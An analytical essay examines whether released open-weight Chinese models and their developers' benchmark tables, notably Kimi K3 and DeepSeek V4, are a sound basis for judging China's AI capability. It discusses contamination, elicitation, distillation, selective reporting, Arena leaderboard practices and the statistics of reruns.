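# Whether released open-weight models are a sound basis for judging Chinese AI capability

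## What released Chinese models are taken to show

Most outside judgements of Chinese artificial intelligence rest on open-weight models and the test scores their developers publish alongside them. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it without the developer. Examples include DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and now Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. K3 is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue it, and so can write prose and computer code. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. People disagree about how much developers' test scores prove, and the disagreement became public within days of K3's announcement.

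The case that China had caught up began with Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers there preferred the Chinese model K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The American models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then the frontier (the most capable models available). Another Axios article extended the conclusion to the whole country in its title, *China just erased America's AI lead*. Experts used to put China six to nine months behind, but the newsletter writer Alberto now put the gap at zero in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*.

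Another newsletter writer, thezvi, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the same model was at least four months behind, with six as his median guess. He quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply to the Axios headline: "No it didn't." Moonshot AI itself acknowledged in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found K3 well below the leading American models at cyberattack tasks, though above GLM-5.2.

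All of this happened before anyone outside Moonshot could download the summer's most discussed open-weight model. Access through the company's own service was also limited. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

### From a score to a country

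Concluding from K3's test results that "China has caught up" requires three inferences, which people in the debate tend to treat as one. The first is from the model's scores to what it can do on tasks it has not seen before. The second is from the model to what its laboratory can build, and the third is from laboratories to what the country can do. An error in any of these can lead outsiders to overestimate or underestimate Chinese capability.

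Scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, Moonshot reports a score of 67.5 for K3. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools and scores the answers. Moonshot used its own harness, and K3 gets 67.3 on DeepSWE's official leaderboard, which uses a different one. The difference is trivial in this case but could be larger in others.

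A benchmark score can overstate a model's capability if test questions or close variants of them were in its training data, because the model can reproduce answers it could not have worked out. This problem is called contamination. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recounts that critics suspected it in Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, and that Meta disputed the charge. One safeguard is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks are not public, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. UK AISI and CAISI use such private tests alongside public ones.

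Tests of a released model can understate its capability if elicitation is weak. Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools, settings and computing budget to get a model's best performance, and it is easy to get wrong. Moonshot, for example, trained K3 to work with the full record of its own earlier reasoning, and warns that output may become "highly unstable" if a harness fails to pass that record back. A tester who misses the warning will blame the model for poor results caused by the setup. Generous elicitation can also mislead. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort for its published results, and thezvi objects that this typically means using many more tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) than Fable or Sol use in similar tests.

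Even if the score is a fair measure of the model, it may be a poor measure of the laboratory because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or judgements of another, usually stronger, model. Companies ordinarily do this with their own models, and the dispute is over using rivals' models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, notes that DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a set of smaller ones. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of using millions of exchanges with American models as training data. If that is right, K3 is evidence of what Moonshot can build with a stronger model to learn from, and weaker evidence of what it could build without one, though how much weaker is unclear. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at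 MIT and Google DeepMind, who thought the results "impossible to explain through distillation alone".

The opposite error is to assume that a laboratory's best published model is the best it has. According to Moonshot's launch post, an early version of K3 was already doing most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently, late in K3's development. Moonshot was therefore using a version of K3 while outsiders were still judging the company by its previous model. This doesn't necessarily mean that the delay was long or that Moonshot was hiding a better model, but even a short delay matters when the disputed gaps in capability are a few months.

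Judging the whole country by one excellent model can overstate China's capacity. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind said, while praising K3, that a small, skilful laboratory may be able to make a frontier model but not afford to serve it. Moonshot's closed subscriptions fit that description. Dylan Patel of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis says Chinese companies can easily rent processors abroad, so a strong model does not establish that China could train the next one on hardware it controls. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

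Looking only at open-weight models can also miss part of China's capability. In March 2026 the highest-rated Chinese model on Arena was Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464 points, and the highest-rated open-weight model from any country was GLM-5, at 1,454. The difference is small, but outsiders could not download the top Chinese model. Gul (2026) argues more broadly, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, that comparing only the best models misses China's depth, because the United States has three frontier champions while China has a changing group of dozens.

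### Why the weights are public

Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source, though speeches and headlines often treat the two as the same. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. In the strict sense, an open-source model comes with its training data and code, or at least with enough of both for others to study and modify the system, though researchers still disagree about the threshold. K3 does not meet this definition. NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of its training data, and the methods of collecting and labelling it, as undisclosed. Outsiders with the weights can run K3 on any test as often as their budget allows, but they cannot search its training data to check whether the test was included.

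A shortage of chips is a large part of the commercial reason for publishing model weights. American export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced processors since 2022, and a company without enough processors cannot serve every potential customer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights avoids this limit because hosting companies elsewhere can run the model on their own machines. More people then use the model, while the laboratory continues to sell subscriptions and paid access for programmers.

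The state also has reasons to favour open releases, since Beijing wants AI in factories, logistics and public services, and cheap models that anyone can adapt serve that aim. Luong leaves open whether the approach is a real preference or a way of coping with the chip shortage. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, finds it surprising that the Chinese government allows such releases at all, and attributes three quarters of the explanation to officials not seeing the risks. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) judges that government support has been substantial but is not guaranteed to continue. On any of these accounts, the policy of openness can change. If a laboratory stopped publishing its weights, outsiders would lose their evidence but could not infer that it had stopped improving.

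Outsiders rely on the released models because they can test them more reliably than closed ones. A closed model is available only through its developer's app or programming interface. Testers can question it there, as Arena's voters do, but they cannot inspect it or run it on their own machines, and they have to trust that the model behind the interface stays the same from week to week. With the weights, a laboratory outside China can fix the version, choose the settings and let someone else repeat the test. But the sample is skewed, because it includes only the models that Chinese companies have chosen to release.

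### Four readings, and who gains from them

Some people argue that benchmark scores overstate Chinese capability. For example, thezvi thinks Moonshot's K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and owes some of its performance to distillation from Claude. He attributes much of the rest to size, since K3 is very big and big models tend to be good. He thinks it will be a while before Moonshot can make a jump like that again.

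The best-known support for the opposite reading, that the releases show real near-parity, is the *AI Index*, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The 2026 edition says that the performance gap between the US and China "has effectively closed", citing the top American model's 2.7% lead over the top Chinese one on Arena in March. The percentage means less than it seems to, because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, and only the differences between them matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the ratings would predict exactly the same votes, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

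The difference was 39 points, which under the Elo formula used in chess means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Based on figures in Fortune (2026), the difference in May 2023 was more than 300 points, or about 85% of votes. Voters' preference for the American model has therefore shrunk substantially. But the gap was smaller in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the leading American model, than when Stanford HAI declared it closed. Votes on everyday questions are also a limited guide to performance on hard ones, and Stanford HAI's report cites research suggesting that a high Arena rating may partly reflect adaptation to Arena.

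Others think the lag is real and measurable. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index, put a later pair of models six to seven months apart, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Such estimates depend less on release dates than first-week reactions do. As thezvi observes, the gap appears to shrink with every Chinese launch and widen every day without one. By late November, Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, though the firm had changed its method in the meantime.

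A fourth group treats frontier scores as only part of national capability. Luong argues that widespread use of cheap models in Chinese factories and robots may produce data that American companies cannot easily match, even if American models stay ahead on benchmarks. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, has collected six such beliefs. Three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern outcomes (commercial success, use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy).

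She disputes them, pointing out that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and that abundant electricity does not make up for missing chips. She argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for usable capability. That is a fair objection to most of the inputs, but it is less decisive against Luong, whose claim is about an advantage that might build up over years and that no current benchmark is designed to detect.

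Nearly everyone in this debate has a stake in the answer. After K3's success, Moonshot told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing their own listings, at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also writes the rules on chip exports, and an earlier CAISI report referred in its title to the "shortcomings and risks" of DeepSeek's models. These interests are a reason to compare CAISI's measurements with other people's, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

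People on opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation can cite similar estimates of the American lead while disagreeing about how to use it. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI until March, called Kimi K3 worrying and used it to attack new state rules and proposals for federal licensing of the most advanced models, according to Mediafax's *Kimi K3, noul model AI al chinezilor, zguduie piața*, a Romanian report based on Le Figaro. He has put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, which thinks it may be necessary to slow AI down for safety, puts the lead at six and a half months and stresses that China could not keep up without American chips.

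Some of the more useful evidence comes from people who speak against their own interests. Chinese officials embraced K3 as proof of indigenous innovation, but Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3*, found some Chinese developers and technology commentators far less convinced. Ball works for a competitor of Moonshot and describes a world dominated by open-weight models as a "dystopian hellscape", yet he called K3 a very good model, level in coding sessions with the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That would put K3 roughly three and a half to six and a half months behind at launch, which is compatible with Moonshot's own admission that it trails the leaders. The admission may have done Moonshot little harm, however, because a modest overall verdict makes the accompanying table of scores easier to believe, and Moonshot chose what to include in that table.

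## The developers' own benchmark reports

Moonshot's table for K3 is typical of how laboratories present a new model. A release comes with a launch post or a longer technical report, usually built around a table that compares the new model with its rivals on a set of benchmarks. These scores are self-reported, meaning the developer ran or collected them itself. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calls such evaluations advertisements as well as scorecards, in a field where developers "grade their own homework". Most of the numbers in these tables are probably accurate, and the developer's influence lies mainly in the choices behind them.

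### What the developer chooses

The developer chooses the benchmarks and the rival models. It often tests the rivals itself too, and careless testing can make them look weaker than they are. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a 2025 attempt by Chandak and colleagues to replicate seven papers which claimed that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had improved models' reasoning. The group could not find the improvements, because the papers had reported scores for the original models that were much too low.

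Developers can avoid that problem by copying rivals' scores from elsewhere, but two laboratories may have run the same test differently. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight reran the comparison models under one setup, while 22 took some or all of the rival scores from other reports. Eight of the 40 included any third-party evaluation.

Benchmark scores also depend on the reasoning budget, which is how much a model may write to itself before it answers. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives results for V4 Pro at three settings. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the model scored 7.7% with no preliminary reasoning, 34.5% at the high setting and 37.7% at the maximum. DeepSeek used the maximum when comparing V4 Pro with other companies' models. The American models' scores also come from high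 or maximum settings, so the comparison was reasonably even-handed, but the difference between high and maximum matters when margins are small. V4 Pro beats Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on eight benchmarks at the maximum setting and would beat it on five at the high setting.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. For V4's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, DeepSeek had the model write 32 solutions to each problem, then simulated a contestant who submits up to ten of them in random order, with a penalty for failures. Human contestants can resubmit too, so the method is defensible, but the resulting rating of 3,206 doesn't measure what a user gets from asking once. DeepSeek also ran its programming tests in its own harness, with a limit of 500 steps per task.

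The developer chooses which version of a model to test, so it could report scores at full precision and then serve customers a quantised version, whose parameters are stored less precisely to save memory. K3's users should lose little performance to quantisation, because Moonshot AI trained the model to work at low precision and publishes the weights in that form.

### DeepSeek V4 against two suites

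CAISI read DeepSeek's data as showing that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek's table fits that reading, although V4 Pro leads Opus 4.6 on only 8 of the 21 rows where both have scores, and GPT-5.4 on only 6 of 17, with one tie. Nine of Opus 4.6's 13 leads over V4 Pro are smaller than 2.5 points, while all eight of V4 Pro's are at least that large, so most readers would call those two models level.

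DeepSeek describes its model more modestly in the text of its report than in the benchmark table. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier on reasoning, and slightly behind the best closed models at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. DeepSeek also built a private test of 30 programming tasks, selected from about 200 it collected from its own engineers' work. V4 Pro solved 67%, against 47% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so by DeepSeek's own figures V4 is at least five months behind on this work.

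CAISI disputed the table with a two-panel figure. The first panel shows benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, on which V4 appears roughly on par with American models. The second shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite that DeepSeek's report did not include, on which V4 lags. On three of these, a set of abstract puzzles, a programming test and a cybersecurity test, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. CAISI had committed to the suite before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, which makes it less likely that a faulty setup explains the gap.

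The figure is good evidence that V4's scores on DeepSeek's benchmarks don't carry over to other tests. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek chose benchmarks that favoured V4. CAISI wrote the programming test, PortBench, and has not made it public, so DeepSeek could hardly have run it and hidden a bad result. V4 might do worse on unfamiliar tests because DeepSeek chose favourable benchmarks, because it trained the model towards them, or because of contamination, and any of these would produce the same two panels.

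The second panel is also selective, since CAISI captioned it as benchmarks on which V4 lags. CAISI's full results include four more tests that DeepSeek did not report: three mathematics contests and a science benchmark. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all four, by one to five points. CAISI's overall estimate of an eight-month lag includes those tests, and is closer to DeepSeek's stated three to six months than to the two months CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's data.

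### The 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3

Moonshot's table was longer and its result looked better. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), counted wins for K3 over Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, over GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and over Claude Fable 5 on 12. A recount of Moonshot AI's table gives the same totals. However, the 35 entries include five benchmarks listed twice, once with tools and once without, so there are 30 distinct tests. Moonshot created three of them.

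Of the table's 35 rows, 12 are agentic tests, 12 are vision tests, eight are coding tests, and three are tests of reasoning and knowledge. scaling01 considers some of the coding tests informative because their tasks are long and broad, and he accepts that K3 is comparable to the American frontier models at coding. He finds no tests of long documents, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, serious mathematics or pure reasoning, and no data on how many tokens K3 needs to reach an answer. He concludes that the table cannot show that K3 is better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

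Some of these gaps were in areas where K3 was weak. It had weak results in the government cyberattack tests, and it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, in Epoch AI's early results on the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. But another gap, the missing long-document test, was in an area where K3 was strong. Moonshot AI later published a longer table in K3's model card, with scores collected up to 23 July, in which K3 got 74.7 on a long-document benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.7 and Fable 5 at 70.0.

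The longer table adds 16 results and drops one of the in-house tests. If Moonshot had already published K3's best results at launch, K3 should have done worse on the added ones. It did slightly better on them, measured by wins, ties and losses.

| K3 against | Launch table (won, tied, lost) | Added results (won, tied, lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30, 0, 5 | 16, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19, 1, 14 | 11, 0, 5 |
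| Claude Fable 5 | 12, 1, 22 | 5, 0, 7 |

This is only mildly reassuring, because Moonshot also chose the additions, which still lack a dedicated cybersecurity test and an equivalent of FrontierMath. Some of the original scores also changed within the week. K3's score on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, rose from 73.2 to 76.5, and its score on APEX-Agents rose from 37.6 to 41.0. Each change moved K3 from behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to ahead of both. But Fable 5's score on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench also rose, from 84.6 to 88.0, which cut K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3.

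The footnotes show how much a score can depend on the test settings. K3 scores 91.2 on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, with a setup that condenses the model's earlier work when that work grows too long. Without that setup it scores 90.4, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also beats Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, but Moonshot AI acknowledges that on 35% of the tasks, Fable 5 refused requests under Anthropic's usage policy and the older Opus 4.8 handled them instead. K3's lead is therefore partly due to Anthropic's restrictions, which matter to a customer choosing a product but less to someone estimating what American laboratories can build.

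Other choices went against Moonshot's interest. On Terminal-Bench, it reported the best score anyone had obtained for each rival in any harness. On its own coding benchmark, it reported K3's score of 72.9 in the Kimi Code harness, although K3 had reached 73.7 in Anthropic's. Most importantly, it compared K3 with the two strongest American models available and published every result where K3 lost to them.

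Others often omit these qualifications when they report the results. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot AI claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But Moonshot AI used those words to describe a single experiment, in which the models had up to 24 hours to speed up four kernels. GPT-5.6 Sol beats K3 on 14 rows of the full table. NVIDIA's page for K3 repeats results from ten benchmarks without rivals' scores, and omits Humanity's Last Exam, on which K3 trailed Fable 5 by about ten points.

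### How true numbers can mislead

Selective reporting can badly mislead readers even if every score is accurate. Imagine two equally good models, A and B, and 100 benchmarks on which chance decides the winner. Each model will win about 50. If A's developer publishes only 35 of A's wins, readers see a record of 35 to 0, and anyone who reruns those tests will confirm the results. A reader who took the 35 for a fair sample would conclude that A is far better, since two equal models would produce such a record only about once in 34 billion tries.

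Readers would suspect a table like that, so no sensible developer would publish one. A table that leaves out only some of the losses is more believable. If A's developer publishes all 50 wins and 25 of the 50 losses, A seems to win two times out of three, and its developer looks candid about its failures.

The published losses therefore limit how extreme benchmark selection can have been, but don't rule it out. Moonshot clearly did not choose its benchmarks to make K3 look better than Fable 5, since K3 loses 22 of those comparisons. The 30 wins over Opus 4.8 could reflect a better model, a favourable choice of tests, or both. Developers may also select whole categories of tests. Models that do well on one vision test tend to do well on others, so a developer with a strong vision model can improve its record by adding vision tests, without discarding individual bad results.

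Small leads deserve particular caution. The Decoder counted about seven first places for K3, and the launch table shows seven outright and one shared. Two of the seven outright leads are only 0.1 and 0.2 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analysed 14 benchmarks and found that, after allowing for chance, more than one model was in the leading group on 12 of them. On seven of the 14, luck had raised the top score by more than a percentage point. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the top scorer on a noisy test has probably benefited from luck as well as ability.

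### Several attempts behind one score

A developer can also raise a score by running several copies of a model at once. Moonshot published benchmark results for one Kimi model in a "heavy" mode, which ran eight instances on the same question and used another to combine their answers. People who used the model's API or downloaded its weights could not simply switch this mode on. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on a later model, describes a different parallel method called Agent Swarm, which splits a complex task into parts that agents work on simultaneously.

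Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 20% of the time. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A system that combines these attempts would be 83% accurate if it always recognised the correct answer, but only 20% accurate if it chose at random. Real systems usually fall in between, and they gain less than the formula suggests because copies of the same model tend to fail on the same questions. A single attempt is still correct only 20% of the time, and matching the headline performance requires at least eight times as much computing.

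Heavy-mode scores are useful for estimating the best performance a laboratory can get from a model. They are misleading when compared with a rival's single-attempt score or taken for ordinary performance. DeepSeek reported one such score well. V4 scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, using a compute-intensive process that generated many informal solutions, filtered them and turned the remaining ones into formal proofs. *DeepSeek-V4* lists this result under a "frontier regime", separate from a "practical regime" with fewer tools and limited attempts.

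The K3 table raises less concern on this point. Moonshot AI says the maximum effort setting used for the scores was also the default for customers at launch. The clearest exception is ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles, where a puzzle counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. However, this is the benchmark's official rule, and Moonshot applied it to rival models too.

### Whether this is a Chinese habit

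The best-documented case of selective testing involves American companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studies two million votes on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It finds that Arena let some developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. It also reports that the version on the public leaderboard did not have to match the one customers could use.

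Picking the best of many variants raises the winner's score even when the variants are equally good. If voting noise gave the ratings of 27 identical models a standard deviation of ten points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high. In practice the variants differ, so part of the winner's lead will be real, and a developer that releases the winning variant has made a better product. The objection is that readers see one rating and don't know about the other 26.

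Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on an Arena-based test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Since the strongest Chinese models of that period were mostly open-weight, Arena probably favoured American models over Chinese ones, if anything.

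*The Leaderboard Illusion* acknowledges that many of its researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena. The paper later passed peer review at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. LMArena, the organisation behind Arena, disputes the charge of favouritism. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may submit as many private variants as capacity allows, that large laboratories submit more because they build more, and that Cohere itself had nine models tested before release in 2025. This addresses the complaint about unequal access but does not remove the bias that comes from publishing the best of many scores.

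American launch reports have been open to the same criticism. *GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication as common among model providers and cites a self-reported score for Google's Gemini that outsiders could not match. Google's 2023 paper reported 71.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while outside researchers got 65.22%. The gap could come from different prompts or settings, so it doesn't prove that Google did anything improper. The same caution should apply when a Chinese model scores lower in outside tests.

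A missing benchmark result can also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, because it judged the grading unreliable, and DeepSeek's table has an empty cell for GPT-5.4 on that test. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) supports OpenAI's complaint. Its automated audit of 168 benchmarks found major faults in about a quarter of the tasks, and removing faulty tasks changed the ranking of models. Readers can't tell from an empty cell whether a developer dropped a test because it was flawed, because the result was unflattering, or for both reasons.

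To show that Chinese developers report benchmarks more selectively than American developers do, researchers would need to fix a list of benchmarks in advance and run them on Chinese and American models released at around the same time. They could then compare each model's standing on the benchmarks its developer featured with its standing on the rest. A larger average drop for the Chinese models would support the charge, provided that the researchers excluded private tests that no developer could have reported and found a way to separate selection from contamination. CAISI made roughly this comparison for DeepSeek V4, but its evaluation has no matching figure for the benchmarks that Anthropic and OpenAI featured at their own launches, so there is no way to know whether V4's drop is unusual.

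Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of the benchmarks that Chinese and American developers choose to report, although some of the material for one exists. Wang and colleagues took part of their list of benchmarks from five recent launches, two American (Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4) and three Chinese (GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). They used the list to look for faulty questions and did not compare the developers' choices by country.

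## Rerunning the published scores and repeating the training

It is hard to establish whether Chinese developers choose flattering benchmarks, but easier to check whether they report their scores accurately, by rerunning the tests on the published weights. People call this replication, but they also use the word for two other exercises, which address different questions.

A rerun tests the same weights on the same questions. It can expose an invented or careless score, and a matching result confirms that the developer reported honestly. A new test of the same skill, such as fresh mathematics problems in place of a published exam, shows whether the model's ability extends beyond questions its developer could have seen. Repeating the training means building a comparable model from the developer's description. If this works, the published method is enough to produce the result, which is evidence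 about the laboratory as well as the model.

A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. One that had memorised a test's questions would score well in every rerun but badly on new questions. Repeating its training on the same contaminated data would produce another model with the same fault.

### The steps of a rerun

CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 are examples of careful reruns. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using services run by the developers or other hosting companies. It warns in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that tests run through those services may give different results.

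The tester then has to choose a precision. GLM-5.2 comes in an unquantised version with 16 bits per weight and a quantised 8-bit version, known as FP8, which needs about half the memory. CAISI used FP8 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. Storing weights at 8 bits often reduces performance only slightly. Outside engineers who tested another family of models, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), found FP8 nearly lossless, though a 4-bit format produced invalid numbers in part of the smaller model.

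The developer's recommended settings matter too. Temperature and top-p control how randomly the model chooses each token, while other settings limit the length of its input and answer. CAISI followed the recommendations for all of these. It also preserved the models' earlier reasoning between steps and ran them at the maximum reasoning setting.

Agentic tests also need a harness and a token budget. CAISI used ReAct, a basic harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool, and allowed 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including those it rereads at each step, counts as a further 0.02. A model that wrote 200,000 tokens, read 400,000 new ones, and reread enough earlier text to bring its total input to ten million would use 492,000 weighted tokens, almost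 the whole budget.

CAISI checked its setup for GLM-5.2 by reproducing the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, as it had for V4. This time it also reproduced a score on AIME 2026, a mathematics exam, partly to verify that FP8 had not noticeably weakened the model. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond in CAISI's run, and Moonshot AI lists it at 91.2% in K3's model card.

Even a careful tester can get a low score by wording the prompt differently. On three other mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence level. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 got 98.6% on one of these tests, OTIS-AIME 2025, against 97.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, so a drop of that size would have put GLM-5.2 clearly behind. CAISI does not explain the effect. The model may reason better with the prompt, or the grader may find its answers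 more easily.

CAISI probably did not give this prompt to every model, since its scores for DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 on the three tests match those it published in May, before GLM-5.2 existed. Using each developer's recommended prompt is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it makes small differences between models harder to interpret.

### What a matching score proves

The available reruns suggest that Chinese developers report their scores honestly. Epoch AI compared self-reported GPQA-Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models from eight laboratories, released between 2023 and 2025. The two Chinese models had the smallest gaps. Epoch AI measured 71.7% for DeepSeek's R1, against a reported 71.5%, and 70.7% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, against a reported 71.1%. The largest gap was for an American model, Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta reported at 69.8% and Epoch AI measured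 at 67%.

None of the eight gaps was statistically significant. But Epoch AI's standard errors were two to three points, so a developer could have added three points to its score without failing the check. The comparison also covers only one benchmark, which is easy to rerun because its questions are multiple-choice and need no tools.

Rerunning a test can confirm that a model's published score was reported honestly, but it doesn't show that the model would do as well on other tests. If the GPQA-Diamond questions had been in GLM-5.2's training data, CAISI would have reproduced the inflated score just as closely.

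### How much of a score is luck

Even a perfect rerun will rarely give exactly the same score, because a model's output is partly random. The score also depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include. If a model has probability p of answering a typical question correctly and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is how much the score would typically vary across many tests of the same size and difficulty.

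DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on OTIS-AIME 2025, which has 30 questions. For a single run, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03/30), or 3.1 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of about two standard errors either side gives an impossible upper limit of 103%, because this simple method fails when scores are close to 100%. The Wilson interval, a better method, gives a range of about 83% to 99% for a model that gets 29 of 30 questions right, so a single run of such a test can't distinguish an excellent model from a merely good one.

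Larger tests are more precise, though not by as much as people might expect. V4 scored 74% on the 489 SWE-bench Verified tasks that CAISI uses. The standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26/489), or 2.0 points, so the 95% range is about 70% to 78%. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on the same test, which is too close to V4's score to say which model is better. Each model would have to attempt about 3,700 tasks for a two-point difference at this level to exceed the 95% margin, assuming that their results are independent.

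Repeating a test reduces some of this error. CAISI reports a standard error of only 1.2 points for V4 on the 30-question test. A single run of 30 questions cannot produce V4's score of 97.1%, so CAISI must have averaged several runs. Averaging removes much of the luck in the model's answers, but it does not reduce the error that comes from using only those 30 questions.

Commercial testers sometimes read too much into small changes. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max scored 70.6 and 72.8 in two runs of SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. The model also responded much more slowly in one run, and the company treats the two runs as different measurements. That may be right, but chance alone could easily produce a 2.2-point gap.

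### How outsiders understate a model

A failed rerun is harder to interpret than a successful one, because mistakes in the setup usually lower the score. The clearest example is Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models. In a test of 4,000 requests, K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls (requests to use a program such as a search engine) on Moonshot's own service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that K2 made only 218 when an engineer first ran it on vLLM.

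The weights were fine, but vLLM was dropping a setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so K2 often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM was also converting empty messages into a form that K2's template could not handle, and rejecting tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format. After the engineer and Moonshot fixed the template problems, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

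The remaining gap arose because K2 sometimes tried to use tools that were not available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. Some of K2's official performance therefore came from software that Moonshot had not released with the weights. The official result is the right one for judging what Moonshot can deliver, but it overstates what the weights can do on their own.

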